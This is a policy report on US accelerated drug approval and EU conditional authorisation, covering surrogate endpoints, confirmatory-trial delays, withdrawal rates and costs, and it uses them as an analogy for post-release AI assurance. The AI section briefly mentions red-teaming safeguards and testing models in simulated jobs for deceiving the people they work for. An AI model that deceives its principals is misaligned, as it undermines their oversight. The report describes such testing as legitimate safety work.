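# Accelerated and conditional drug approval as a precedent for post-market AI assurance

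## How drugs are approved before full proof, and the parallel question for AI

In 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created accelerated approval, which lets a drug for a serious condition onto the market on early evidence. The FDA must judge that some early measure is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients, and the company must then prove that benefit after approval. The European Union added its own version in 2006, the conditional marketing authorisation, which lasts one year at a time and requires the company to deliver the missing data by set dates. Under either procedure, patients may get a useful drug years sooner, but some will take a drug that turns out not to help.

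Developers of artificial intelligence face a similar trade-off. They can test a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) for dangers before release, or release it and learn about some of the dangers from its use. Experience with early drug approval may help in deciding how far learning from use can replace testing, but much depends on legal details, such as who has to act when a promised study is late.

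### Ordinary approval

A new drug normally goes through three phases of testing in people. In phase 1, researchers give it to a few dozen volunteers, mostly to learn what dose the body tolerates. In phase 2, they give it to perhaps a hundred or several hundred patients with the disease and look for signs that it works. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred or several thousand patients.

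In phase 3 trials, a computer usually assigns patients to the two groups at random. If doctors chose, they might give the new drug to their fitter patients, which would make it look better than it is. Random assignment balances age, fitness and unrecorded factors across the groups, except for chance differences, and statisticians can calculate how large those are likely to be.

Before a company may sell a drug, US law requires "substantial evidence" that it works, from adequate and well-controlled investigations. For decades FDA generally took this to mean two trials. In 1997, Congress explicitly allowed FDA to accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", meaning supporting material such as data on a related drug (Mondaq, *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised "substantial Evidence" Draft Guidance*, 2026). FDA published a revised draft of its guidance on this standard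 in June 2026, and lawyers differ over how far it goes. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness* (2026) says the focus has shifted from two trials to one, while *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach* finds no explicit endorsement of a single-trial default. Although the ordinary standard is changing, it still differs from accelerated approval in what the trials have to measure.

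### Surrogate endpoints

An endpoint is the outcome a trial measures. *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), an FDA draft guidance on accelerated approval, defines a clinical endpoint as one that directly measures how a patient feels, functions or survives. A surrogate endpoint is a substitute measure, such as a blood test or a scan, that researchers think predicts such an outcome.

In trials of drugs for advanced solid tumours, radiologists measure each patient's tumours on scans before treatment and every few weeks afterwards. Under the criteria that most of these trials follow, a patient has responded if the summed diameters of the measured tumours fall by at least 30%. Solid tumours seldom shrink that much on their own, so a company can treat about a hundred patients, with no comparison group, and learn within months whether the drug is active against the cancer.

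Survival takes much longer to measure. Patients with the same cancer live for very different lengths of time, so the trial needs a randomised comparison group, and researchers have to wait until enough patients have died to tell the groups apart. In multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, FDA put the median survival of newly diagnosed patients at around seven to ten years, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA outlines draft policy on MRD, complete response for accelerated approvals*. In January 2026, the agency proposed a much quicker surrogate: whether a test that can detect one tumour cell among 100,000 normal cells still finds any.

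A tumour can shrink without the patient living longer. A drug might shrink tumours in a third of patients for four months, until resistant cells grow back, while its side effects shorten the lives of some of the others. Only a trial that compares deaths with and without the drug would show the net effect on survival.

Cardiologists faced the same problem in the 1980s. Patients who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack die more often, and several drugs suppress the extra beats. In 1989, researchers running a randomised trial that measured deaths stopped treatment with two of the drugs because patients taking them were dying more often than patients on placebo. FDA cites drugs of this type as an example of why a correlation between a surrogate and an outcome does not establish that changing the surrogate will improve the outcome. The agency says the best support for a surrogate comes from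 studies of treatments that helped patients, in which larger changes in the surrogate went with larger improvements. Such data are often scarce or missing for rare diseases.

FDA sorts surrogate endpoints by the evidence behind them. A wide variety of drugs that lower blood pressure have also reduced strokes and heart disease, so FDA accepts lower blood pressure as a basis for ordinary approval. A fever reducer lowers the temperature of a patient with an infection, but the lower temperature is not evidence that the infection is improving. Accelerated approval is for surrogates between these two, whose link to patient benefit is plausible and partly supported but unproven.

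### Accelerated approval, step by step

FDA wrote the rule during the HIV crisis. Most people who developed AIDS died within a few years, and many would have died before a trial that measured survival could finish. Activists had protested at FDA's headquarters. The agency proposed the rule in April 1992 and finalized it that December. It has since used the procedure well beyond HIV, and extensively for cancer drugs.

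To qualify for accelerated approval, a drug must treat a serious or life-threatening condition and offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. Regulators approve a drug for an indication, meaning a particular disease and patient group, so the same drug can have ordinary approval for one cancer and accelerated approval for another.

The company then needs an early measure that FDA will accept, usually a surrogate endpoint. It can also be an intermediate clinical endpoint, which is a real effect on patients that shows up early, such as short-term relief in a chronic disease where only lasting relief would matter much. Survival cannot serve as the early measure. According to FDA's *Accelerated Approval Council Activities Report CY 2025*, neither the statute nor the agency's rules provide for it. This seems reasonable, since a drug already shown to extend life has little benefit left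 to confirm.

The legal test is whether an effect on the measure is "reasonably likely to predict" clinical benefit. Nobody has attached a probability to that phrase. FDA calls the decision a matter of judgement that depends on biological plausibility and empirical evidence, and it rules out reliance on pharmacological activity alone. It declines to say in general what clinical evidence would be enough, because this varies by case. Two competent reviewers can therefore disagree about the same data.

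FDA formally holds these drugs to the same standards of safety and effectiveness as any other. The company must still supply substantial evidence that the drug affects the surrogate, but it remains uncertain whether that effect will help patients. In practice, the trials are also generally smaller or shorter, so doctors know less about rare or delayed side effects. If none of 300 patients suffers a given harm, statisticians can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one in a hundred (three divided by the number of patients).

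By the day of approval, FDA must set the conditions for the confirmatory trial, which the company must run to show that the expected benefit is real. The drug's label must disclose the uncertainty about benefit, and the company must send FDA its advertising before using it. The confirmatory trial would normally use a clinical endpoint in the same disease, but once the drug is on sale, patients have little reason to join a study in which they might not receive it. Cancer researchers often avoid this problem by running the trial in patients at an earlier stage of the same cancer. A company can also design a single trial in which an early analysis of the surrogate endpoint supports accelerated approval and a later analysis tests the benefit itself.

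If the trial verifies the benefit, FDA releases the company from the requirement, and the drug has ordinary approval for that indication. This step is called conversion. FDA may withdraw the approval instead, by an expedited procedure, on any of four grounds:

- the company fails to conduct the required study with due diligence;
- the study fails to verify the benefit;
- other evidence demonstrates that the drug is not shown to be safe or effective under its conditions of use;
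- the company spreads false or misleading promotional material about it.

If a trial fails, FDA may withdraw the drug's approval but is not required to. The approval stands until either FDA or the company ends it.

### What Congress changed in 1997, 2012 and 2022

In 1997 Congress wrote the 1992 procedure into statute. In 2012 it told FDA to take into account how severe, rare or prevalent a condition is and whether patients have alternatives. Neither change helped the agency much with companies that were slow to do their studies. FDA had been able to withdraw a drug for lack of "due diligence" since 1992, but *When is a Confirmatory Trial "Underway" or Conducted with "Due Diligence" Enough for Accelerated Approval?* (Tobolowsky, Raver and Valentine, 2025) notes that the meaning of that phrase had long been in question.

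Congress returned to accelerated approval in December 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA). Some companies had not settled a protocol or enrolled a patient more than a year after approval, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA Explains When an Accelerated Approval Trial Is “Underway”* (2025). To address such delays, FDORA requires FDA to specify the conditions of the confirmatory study by the date of approval. These may include enrolment targets and a completion date, so that the agency can cite a specific failure if a company misses them. Companies must report progress about every 180 days, and FDA must publish what they report. The law also created a council inside FDA to keep the use of accelerated approval consistent.

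FDORA also changed the withdrawal procedure. Under the older law, the company was entitled to an informal hearing. Now the company gets notice and an explanation, a meeting with the FDA Commissioner or a delegate, and a written appeal, and the public can comment. FDA must also consult an advisory committee if the company asks for one and no committee has already considered the matter.

The strongest change is probably the power to require that a confirmatory trial be underway before approval. AgencyIQ's *FDA’s new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process* notes that FDA had already begun to demand this of certain companies before Congress made the authority explicit. FDA has more leverage before approval, when it can refuse the company's application, than afterwards, when it would have to take the drug away from patients already using it.

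### When a trial is "underway"

Congress did not define when a confirmatory trial is "underway". FDA proposed a definition in its January 2025 draft guidance, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway*, which complements the more general draft of December 2024. Under this definition, the trial must have a target completion date consistent with diligent conduct, the company's progress and plans must give sufficient assurance that the trial will finish on time, and enrolment must have begun. For cancer drugs, FDA gives as a benchmark the median time from accelerated approval to verified benefit, which is about three years.

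FDA sets no minimum number of patients. It proposes to compare the enrolment rate and the number of participating hospitals or clinics with targets the company suggests. Where it expects recruitment to be especially hard after approval, it may insist that enrolment be complete first. It may also waive the requirement, for instance when the trial has to wait for an outbreak, or in some rare diseases with very few patients.

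Tobolowsky and colleagues, lawyers whose article appeared on a blog about FDA law, collected cases that give a better sense of the range:

- In November 2022, just before FDORA, ADC Therapeutics disclosed that FDA wanted the confirmatory trial of its lymphoma drug camidanlumab tesirine "well underway and ideally fully enrolled" when the company applied.
- In March 2024 FDA turned down Regeneron's odronextamab for two lymphoma indications because of the enrolment status of its confirmatory trials, of which only a preliminary safety stage had started.
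- In February 2024 FDA approved lifileucel for advanced melanoma. A month earlier its maker had randomised five of a planned 670 patients and opened ten of 120 planned sites.

The odronextamab refusals fit the later draft well, since FDA writes there that enrolment in a run-in stage does not count. Lifileucel fits less clearly. Its trial had begun enrolling, but only ten of 120 sites were open, which seems weak assurance of timely completion. Tobolowsky and colleagues conclude that FDA has kept great discretion. They also think its request that company and agency agree on the confirmatory trial soon after phase 2 may be impractical when the two have not yet agreed that the surrogate is acceptable.

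Neither draft appears to have become final. FDA's website still marked the January 2025 document as a draft in May 2026, and the December 2024 document, *Accelerated Approval* (2024), as a draft in April 2026. Neither is listed as final in FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, which covers January to 20 October 2026, but that list comes from the agency's drug centre and may omit documents from the Oncology Center of Excellence, which issued the January draft. FDA's *Expedited Programs for Serious Conditions* (2014), which the December draft would partly replace, was still listed as final in June 2026.

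The guidance is still a draft, but FDORA binds companies whatever happens to it, and Gibson Dunn's *FDA to Require Confirmatory Trials Be Underway Prior to Accelerated Approval* (2025) notes that FDA generally follows its draft guidance before making it final. The draft's definition of "underway" only states FDA's intent, however, and FDA can depart from it.

In the December draft, FDA also writes that it should not consider accelerated approval if an adequate confirmatory trial would be infeasible. For extremely rare diseases, the agency has begun to build a separate "plausible mechanism" pathway. BioSpace's *New FDA draft guidance doubles down on expediting approvals* reports that FDA's then leaders announced it in November 2025 for conditions with too few patients for randomised trials.

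### The European route

The European Commission created the conditional marketing authorisation through Regulation 507/2006, under the general EU law on medicines, Regulation 726/2004. Article 14-a of Regulation 726/2004 now contains the main criteria. A company applies to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the agency's committee of national experts gives an opinion, and the Commission decides.

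The route is open to drugs for seriously debilitating or life-threatening diseases, public health emergencies, and rare diseases. A company can apply without comprehensive clinical data if the drug meets four criteria: its benefits must outweigh its risks on the existing data, the company must be likely to provide comprehensive data later, the drug must meet an unmet medical need, and the benefit of having it available immediately must outweigh the risk from the missing data. In an emergency, the EMA can also accept incomplete laboratory and manufacturing data.

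These criteria do not mention surrogate endpoints. A conditional authorisation can rest on tumour shrinkage or on an unfinished survival trial, because European regulators assess whether the whole file is complete enough. The EU has a separate category, authorisation under exceptional circumstances, for drugs whose makers can never be expected to produce comprehensive data.

The EU attaches specific obligations for the company to the authorisation. Each is a study or data submission with a due date, and the EMA publishes the list. The company may have to finish a trial already in progress or start a new one, and the EU can also ask it to collect safety data.

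The authorisation lasts one year. To renew it, the company must apply at least six months before it expires and report on its specific obligations, and the EMA's committee reassesses the drug's benefits and risks. If the company has met all the obligations, the Commission can convert the authorisation into an ordinary one. If it has not, the Commission can refuse renewal, suspend or revoke the authorisation, and impose fines. The one-year limit is not strict, because a drug whose maker applies in time stays on the market until the Commission decides, and there is no limit on the number of renewals.

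| | Accelerated approval (US) | Conditional marketing authorisation (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | FDA rule of 1992; statute since 1997, amended 2012 and 2022 | Regulation 507/2006, under Regulation 726/2004 |
| Eligible drugs | Serious or life-threatening conditions, with an advantage over existing treatment | Serious diseases, emergencies and rare diseases, with an unmet need |
| Early evidence | Effect on a surrogate or intermediate endpoint reasonably likely to predict benefit | Positive benefit-risk balance on incomplete data |
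| What the company owes | Confirmatory trial, with progress reports about every 180 days | Specific obligations with due dates, reviewed at each renewal |
| Duration | No expiry date | One year, renewable |
| If nobody acts | Approval continues | Authorisation lapses |

The last row shows the main difference in design. In the United States, the FDA has to start a proceeding to remove a drug, while in Europe the company has to apply every year to keep it on the market. One would expect the European design to remove failed drugs faster, though the annual renewal could just as easily become a formality.

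### The parallel question for AI

Before releasing a frontier model, developers test what harm it could do. They ask it for help with biological weapons, have it try to break into test computers, and pay people to get around its safeguards. They also put it in simulated jobs and watch whether it deceives the people it works for. The results make up what this report calls pre-release assurance, which is evidence gathered before release that a model's risks are acceptable. Most of this evidence is indirect. For example, the share of dangerous questions a model refuses in a test is something like a surrogate endpoint, since the developer wants to know whether people will use the model to hurt others.

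Developers can learn other things only once a model is in use, such as how criminals combine it with other tools or how months of daily conversation affect a lonely user. This deployment evidence comes from monitoring, incident reports and studies. Rare failures, like rare side effects, also tend to appear only in use, because tests include too few cases to reveal them. Three thousand test conversations without a failure rule out only failure rates above about one in a thousand, and only if the tests resemble real use. In a service that handles ten million conversations a day, a one-in-a-million failure would occur about ten times a day.

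The best reason to let deployment evidence replace some pre-release assurance is that laboratory tests cannot answer certain questions, and delay keeps a useful product from people. This argument is partly true, but it is also convenient for developers, who have competitors. Some would limit exposure through staged release, first restricting a model's users or functions and widening access later. But the comparison with drugs is uneven because accelerated approval mainly postpones proof of benefit. FDA still requires enough information before sale to judge the drug safe for its labelled use, even if smaller trials make that information more limited. A developer that relies on deployment evidence for a dangerous capability postpones evidence about safety, and neither the United States nor the EU requires a regulator's approval before a developer releases a general-purpose model to the public.

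## What became of drugs approved this way

Between June 1992 and December 2024, FDA granted 344 accelerated approvals, according to *Data-Driven Insights*, an analysis by the US advocacy organisation Friends of Cancer Research. The total counts each indication separately, so a drug with three accelerated indications counts three times. At the time of the analysis, FDA had converted 189 of the approvals to full approval, and companies or the agency had withdrawn 45. The other 110 were still unresolved.

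### The withdrawal rate

Of the 234 approvals with a known outcome, 45 (19%) were withdrawn. Dividing by all 344 approvals lowers the rate to 13%, but that in effect counts the 110 approvals with no outcome yet as successes.

Even 19% is probably too low, because failures tend to take longer than successes. Suppose FDA approves 100 drugs on the same day and converts 80 of them after three years, and companies withdraw the other 20 after five. After four years, there are 80 conversions and no withdrawals, so both calculations give a rate of zero. After six, both give the correct 20%. FDA's real approvals date from many different years, and the recent ones resemble this group at year four. Of the 110 open approvals, 87 were less than five years old and 61 less than four.

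The 13% failure rate is a minimum, because it would hold only if FDA eventually converted all 110 open approvals. If the open approvals fail as often as the resolved ones did, the final rate will be 19%. The 23 that had been open for more than five years seem more likely to fail than the newer ones. If all 23 fail and the other 87 fail at the 19% rate, about 85 of 344 will have failed, or 25%. A final rate near 20% seems a fair guess, and 25% would not be surprising.

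A withdrawal does not always mean that a trial failed. *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* (Ronnebaum, 2026, conference abstract) sorts the withdrawals up to December 2025 by reason. Of all accelerated approvals, 8% were withdrawn for lack of clinical benefit, 3% because nobody ran the confirmatory trial, and 2% for safety. Companies requested 92% of the withdrawals themselves, so FDA has seldom had to force one.

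### Trials past their date

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, FDA's parent department, examined the programme in 2022, after the disputed approval of an Alzheimer's drug. Its report, *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, covers the 278 applications that FDA's drug centre approved by this route up to December 2021. Companies had completed the confirmatory trials for 139 of them, after 48 months on average (Craven, *OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval pathway*, 2022). They had withdrawn another 35, and trials for the remaining 104 were still incomplete.

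An incomplete trial is not necessarily late. FDA granted 70 of the 278 approvals in 2020 and 2021, and most of those trials could not be expected to be finished yet. But 35 of the 104 approvals with incomplete trials had at least one trial past its original completion date, and four of these were between five and nearly twelve years late.

Medicare, the public insurer for Americans over 65, and Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes, spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on the 18 drugs behind those 35 late applications. The inspector general counted only spending on the accelerated indications. The public paid this money while evidence of whether the drugs worked was overdue, but some may well have worked, so not all of it was necessarily wasted.

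HHS OIG reviewed FDA's decisions on 24 drugs for its January 2025 follow-up, *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, and had concerns about three. FDA approved all three despite objections from its own reviewers, its outside advisers or both. For two, it relied on analyses that were not in the company's original plan. Two of the three have since left the market, and the third's confirmatory trial is running late.

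Three in 24 is one in eight, but the sample is too small to show much about the whole programme. Even if the investigators had drawn the 24 at random, the result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 32%. The investigators also recommended that FDA define which applications must go to its accelerated approval council. FDA disagreed, and the inspector general closed the recommendation as unimplemented in May 2026. FDA accepted a second recommendation, to keep proper records of its meetings with companies.

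### What conversion proves

Conversion to regular approval often does not mean that a drug has been shown to help patients live longer or better, because FDA can accept a second surrogate endpoint as confirmation. In cancer, this is usually progression-free survival, the time until a patient's tumour grows or the patient dies. FDA might grant accelerated approval because a drug shrank tumours and convert it because the drug delayed their growth, without anyone having shown that patients lived longer.

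*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, March 2025) has the most complete cancer cohort, with 166 indications that received accelerated approval from FDA between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, FDA had converted 102 to full approval, companies or FDA had withdrawn 30, and 34 were still open. Of the 102 confirmatory trials behind the conversions, 34 showed a significant improvement in overall survival. Only 35 reported on quality of life, and 14 of those showed an improvement.

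Tibau and colleagues also graded the trials on a European Society for Medical Oncology scale that combines survival gains, side effects and quality of life. Of the 98 confirmatory trials they could grade, 46 showed high benefit, 29 intermediate and 23 low. The record looks better on this scale than on survival alone, but nearly a quarter of the graded conversions rested on trials that showed low benefit.

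Other cohorts point the same way:

- Of 51 cancer indications that FDA approved in 2012–2020 and later converted, 25 had evidence of longer survival, according to Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*. FDA converted the other 26 on surrogate endpoints.
- Skydel, Egilman and colleagues (2022), in *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, followed 38 drugs of all kinds approved in 2012–2017. FDA had converted 22 by the end of 2020. Nineteen of these had positive confirmatory trials, 14 of them on surrogates. FDA converted one of the others although its trial had failed to show a benefit on the main endpoint.
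- A cohort summarised in IntuitionLabs' *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026* (2026), a company's compilation of published studies, consists of 46 cancer indications approved in 2013–2017, each followed for at least five years. FDA converted 29, but only 20 of the 46 showed a clinical benefit such as longer survival or better quality of life.

*Assessment of Coverage in England of Cancer Drugs* cites an older cohort in which an even lower share of indications had a survival gain, 19 of the 87 still on the market.

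A drug may lack a proven survival benefit because researchers measured survival and found no difference, or because they have no usable survival data. Of the 90 indications in Naci and colleagues' full set, 27 had a survival benefit, 30 had none in randomised trials, and the effect on survival was unknown for 33. In some trials, patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug once their cancer progresses, which narrows the difference in survival between the groups. Patients may also value a longer period without tumour growth even if they don't live longer, for instance if it postpones chemotherapy.

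Cancer drugs given accelerated approval are not clearly less likely than other cancer drugs to have a proven survival benefit. *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* covers all 392 cancer indications that FDA approved between 2006 and 2023, by any route, and reports a survival benefit for 32% of them. The low rate of proven survival gains seems to be common to FDA's cancer drug approvals generally. It matters more for accelerated approval, though, because the justification for early sale was that someone would later check whether the drugs helped patients.

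### The best drugs finished first

Tibau and colleagues found that drugs with larger benefits reached full approval sooner. The median time to full approval was 2.15 years for drugs whose confirmatory trial showed longer survival and 3.70 years for those whose trial did not. Among drugs whose trials reported on quality of life, the median was 2.29 years with an improvement and 4.22 years without. Drugs with high benefit on the European scale took 2.34 years, and the rest took 3.91 years.

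Some of this is statistical, because a trial of a drug with a large effect needs fewer deaths to show it, and the committee overseeing a trial may stop it early when the result is already clear. The type of cancer may also matter. When patients live a long time, trials run for years and often end without a survival result, however good the drug is. Tibau and colleagues compared one factor at a time, so they could not separate these explanations. They also left out the 34 open approvals, which include the slowest cases.

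They recommend that patients and oncologists treat a late confirmation as a warning sign, which seems right as a rule of thumb. Drugs whose labels carried FDA's most serious safety warning at approval also took longer to convert to regular approval (4.61 years against 2.90), so patients spent more time on the drugs whose balance of benefit and harm was least certain.

### Why the counts differ

| Source | What the researchers counted | Converted | Withdrawn | Open | Withdrawn as a share of resolved |
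|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHS OIG | 278 applications to FDA's drug centre, 1992–2021 | 139 (trials completed) | 35 | 104 | 20% |
| Friends of Cancer Research | 344 drug-indication pairs, 1992–2024 | 189 | 45 | 110 | 19% |
| Ronnebaum | Indications, 1992–2025, without vaccines, blood products or cell and gene therapies | 60% | 14% | 26% | 19% |
| Tibau and colleagues | 166 cancer indications, 1992–2022 | 102 | 30 | 34 | 23% |
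| Naci and colleagues | 90 cancer indications, 2012–2020 | 51 | 16 | 23 | 24% |
| Cohort in IntuitionLabs | 46 cancer indications, 2013–2017 | 29 | 10 | 7 | 26% |

The conversion rates in these counts range from 50% to 63%, mostly because the researchers waited different lengths of time. The inspector general's count ended just after a burst of new approvals, so more than a third were still unresolved. In the cohort of 46, every drug had at least five years to resolve, and only seven had not. That cohort has the highest conversion and withdrawal rates in the table.

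The results also depend on whether a study counts drugs or indications, and on which diseases it covers. One application can cover several indications, so a drug with many indications weighs more in a count of indications. Withdrawals make up a larger share of resolved approvals in counts restricted to cancer than in general counts. That might mean cancer drugs fail more often, or that companies and FDA leave failed or unfinished cases open longer in other diseases. There is some evidence for the second explanation, since Friends of Cancer Research found that withdrawals took longer in some other disease areas than the 3.8-year median in cancer.

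The withdrawal rate also depends on whether anybody acts on a failure. IntuitionLabs cites an FDA staff review of 93 cancer indications up to May 2017. FDA had converted 51 of them to regular approval and five had been withdrawn, so withdrawals made up 9% of the resolved indications. By 2024, Tibau and colleagues put the figure at 23%. The rise need not mean that the early evidence behind the drugs had become that much worse. In April 2021, FDA held a public review of cancer indications whose trials had not verified a benefit, and several companies withdrew theirs before it began. Until then, these approvals had stayed open and had not counted as failures in the statistics.

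### Patients and money

Naci and colleagues tried to measure how early access had affected patients. They estimated how many Medicare patients had taken a drug for one of the 90 cancer indications before FDA converted the indication, the company withdrew it, or 2020 ended. Since Medicare does not publish use by indication, they worked out the proportions from one large insurer's claims and scaled them up. They then applied the survival results from the trials to these patients and compared the outcome with survival on older treatment.

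About 178,700 patients had early access. Of these, 30,374 (17%) took a drug for an indication that was later withdrawn, and in 2020 the share was nearly 26%. Early access gained patients an estimated 76,164 years of life by the end of 2022, or about five months each on average. Three approvals, in melanoma and lung cancer, produced 68% of the gain. Forty-one of the 90 indications produced none, and four shortened lives.

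Early access cost Medicare an estimated $20.1 billion more than older treatment would have, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. US assessors commonly regard $100,000 to $150,000 per year as good value. Drugs that later failed accounted for only $2.9 billion of the extra spending. Indications without a survival benefit accounted for $11.9 billion, and many of those later received full approval.

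When the claims data could not show which of two uses a drug was given for, Naci and colleagues assumed it was the one with a survival benefit, which raises the estimated gain. When no survival data existed, they assumed no gain, which lowers it. The total is therefore rough, but the gain is so concentrated in a few drugs that it would probably remain so under different assumptions.

Skydel and colleagues found a much larger sum, $67.9 billion of Medicare and Medicaid spending on 37 drugs between 2012 and 2020. This total includes spending on the drugs' other indications, and $51 billion of it came after conversion. Median annual spending per drug rose from $35 million before conversion to $199 million afterwards. Although many of the confirmatory trials had used surrogates, spending rose about as much as it would have after firm proof. The $67.9 billion, Naci and colleagues' $20.1 billion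 and the inspector general's $18 billion measure different things and overlap, so they cannot be added up.

### Whether confirmation has become faster

Most analysts report that accelerated approvals are now converted to full approval or withdrawn sooner than they used to be. In Ronnebaum's data, the median time to full approval fell from 45.9 months in 1992–2014 to 33.6 months in 2015–2025. IntuitionLabs cites an analysis of cancer approvals in which the median time to conversion fell from 4.3 years for 1992–2013 to 2.3 years for 2014–2024, and the median time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years to 3.2 years.

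Comparisons like these exaggerate the improvement if they group drugs by year of accelerated approval, because the slow cases from recent years are still open and are left out of the median. For example, a drug that FDA approved in 2016 could not have taken 9.5 years to reach withdrawal by the end of 2024.

A better test is to count the studies overdue at a given date. For their 2026 conference abstract, *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, Dardouri and DiStefano searched FDA's database for confirmatory studies that were listed as ongoing or delayed and had passed their original due date by the end of 2025. They found 24, with a median delay of about 4.6 months. Seven were more than a year late, and the longest delay was 59 months. In 2022 the inspector general had counted 35 applications with late trials, the worst of them nearly 12 years behind. The 24 late studies belong to at most 24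 applications, since one application can carry several required studies. The backlog seems to have shrunk, and the most extreme delays are gone.

Dardouri and DiStefano also estimated how many Americans are eligible for the drugs whose studies are late. The estimates range from about 334 people for a treatment for a rare sarcoma to between 33,700 and 36,500 for a lung cancer drug. They include everyone who fits the approved indication, many of whom will never have taken the drug.

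The clearest change since 2021 is that withdrawals have become more frequent. Of the 35 applications withdrawn by the time of the inspector general's 2022 report, 18 had been withdrawn since January 2021. IntuitionLabs cites a similar finding for cancer, where 17 of the 23 withdrawals up to April 2023 came in the preceding three years. In many of these cases, companies were giving up indications whose trials had failed some time before.

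It is too early to credit FDORA with faster trials. At the usual pace of about three years, the first drugs approved under the December 2022 law are only now reaching a decision. Ronnebaum found that companies expect to finish the trials for drugs approved in 2021–2025 after a median of 47.4 months, which is no faster than in the past. But planned dates usually allow more time than companies need. In Skydel and colleagues' sample, FDA had allowed companies a median of 49 months to complete their trials, and the converted drugs reached full approval after a median of 28 months.

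### What doctors did after a failed trial

A failed drug does less damage if doctors stop prescribing it before the regulator acts. Catherine Hwang and colleagues examined this in a research letter described in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval* (Craven, 2025). They followed four uses of three cancer drugs among 762,752 commercially insured patients. In each case, the confirmatory trial had failed and the company had given up the indication, but doctors could still prescribe the drug for it because the drug stayed on sale for other indications.

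Monthly use of three of the four drugs had been rising before the news of the failed trials, and it fell afterwards, for one lymphoma drug by 344 per million patients. Hwang and colleagues conclude that prescribing fell quickly in response to the failed trials, although not to zero. Some subgroups of patients had seemed to benefit from the lymphoma drug, so its continued use may have been reasonable.

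Formal withdrawal came between one and 47 months after the negative results, so in some cases doctors reacted well before it. The trial results appeared between 12 and 113 months after approval, and use mostly rose during that time. At least for these drugs, the wait for results seems to have exposed more patients than the slow response to them. However, four uses in one specialty are limited evidence, and oncologists may follow new trials more closely than other doctors do. Use may also have fallen because insurers refused to pay.

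### The European record

The EU has used its route less often. In the first ten years, from July 2006 to June 2016, it granted 30 conditional authorisations, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Conditional marketing authorisation*. The European Commission converted 11 of them to standard authorisations, after a median of 4.2 years and a maximum of just over seven. Companies withdrew two pandemic influenza vaccines for commercial reasons. The other 17 were still conditional, and none had been so for more than five years. The Commission did not revoke or suspend any.

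The annual renewal removed no failed drugs in its first decade. It may have been a formality, but the EMA had also been selective about which drugs it authorised. The agency considered conditional authorisation in 22 other cases that ended in a negative opinion or withdrawal by the company, 19 of them because the benefits did not outweigh the risks. With only 11 completed cases, the absence of failures could also be partly luck.

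Delays were common but mostly moderate. Of the 83 specific obligations for which the EMA gives due dates, 24 were extended, 11 of them by more than a year and the longest by five years. Slow recruitment was often a reason. In some cases, the drug worked better or the disease was milder than expected. One study had to wait for more patients to die before it could give a survival result, and another stopped because too few patients had developed the complication it was meant to measure.

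The EMA reports that companies generally met their due dates, with only four of 57 completed obligations arriving more than a month late. But the agency had already extended the due date for 17 of the 57, which makes that record less impressive. *Postauthorization Changes to Specific Obligations of Conditionally Authorized Medicines* (2019), a separate study of nearly the same period, reports 39 changes to 27 of 69 obligations (39%). This share is higher than the EMA's 29% for extensions because it includes changes to what the company had to do as well as changes to due dates.

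Use of the route has since grown quickly. *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines* reports that the EU had granted 89 conditional authorisations by the end of 2023, 42 of them in the preceding four years. Cancer medicines made up more than half of those granted between 2017 and 2022. *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* reports that most of these cancer approvals rested on small single-arm studies with surrogate endpoints, and that fewer than half had been converted to standard authorisation or withdrawn by March 2025. Even the most recent had by then been on the market for more than two years. The run without revocations ended in 2024, when the EU revoked its authorisation of the liver drug obeticholic acid.

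## HIV drugs, imatinib and COVID-19 vaccines, where confirmation came

Most accelerated approvals that reach a decision end in full approval, and a few of these drugs changed the course of a disease. The best cases for early approval are the HIV drugs of the 1990s, the leukaemia drug imatinib and the first COVID-19 vaccine sold in the EU.

### HIV: from cell counts to viral load

HIV destroys CD4 cells, white blood cells that help direct the immune response. People usually stay well for years after infection, then develop the infections and cancers that define AIDS once their CD4 count has fallen far enough. The first HIV drug, zidovudine, did not need a surrogate endpoint because its trial showed a difference in deaths within months. Of 282 patients with advanced disease, 19 on placebo died, compared with one on the drug. The FDA gave it ordinary approval in 1987.

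Patients' groups did not want to wait for mortality data on every later drug. Joseph Ross, a professor of medicine at Yale, describes the 1992 rule as a response to these groups, who wanted access to drugs still in development, in Precision Medicine Online's *With New Authorities, FDA Continuing to Balance Access, Uncertainty in Accelerated Approval*. The CD4 count was the obvious early measure, and FDA approved didanosine in October 1991 largely because the drug raised it. In June 1992, zalcitabine became the first drug to go through the new procedure.

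The CD4 count was a weaker guide to survival than many had hoped. In the Concorde trial, researchers gave zidovudine to 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms, either at once or only when their disease progressed. Those treated at once kept higher CD4 counts, but 92% of them were alive after three years, compared with 94% of those whose treatment was deferred. In 1995, the Delta trial showed that adding didanosine or zalcitabine to zidovudine did reduce deaths among people new to treatment. This confirmed that the two added drugs were useful, three to four years after FDA approved them.

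The activists drew different lessons. In 1994, the Treatment Action Group, which had grown out of the protest movement, asked FDA not to grant accelerated approval to the next drug, saquinavir, until its maker had a large trial measuring illness and death. Other activists opposed the request, and FDA approved saquinavir in December 1995.

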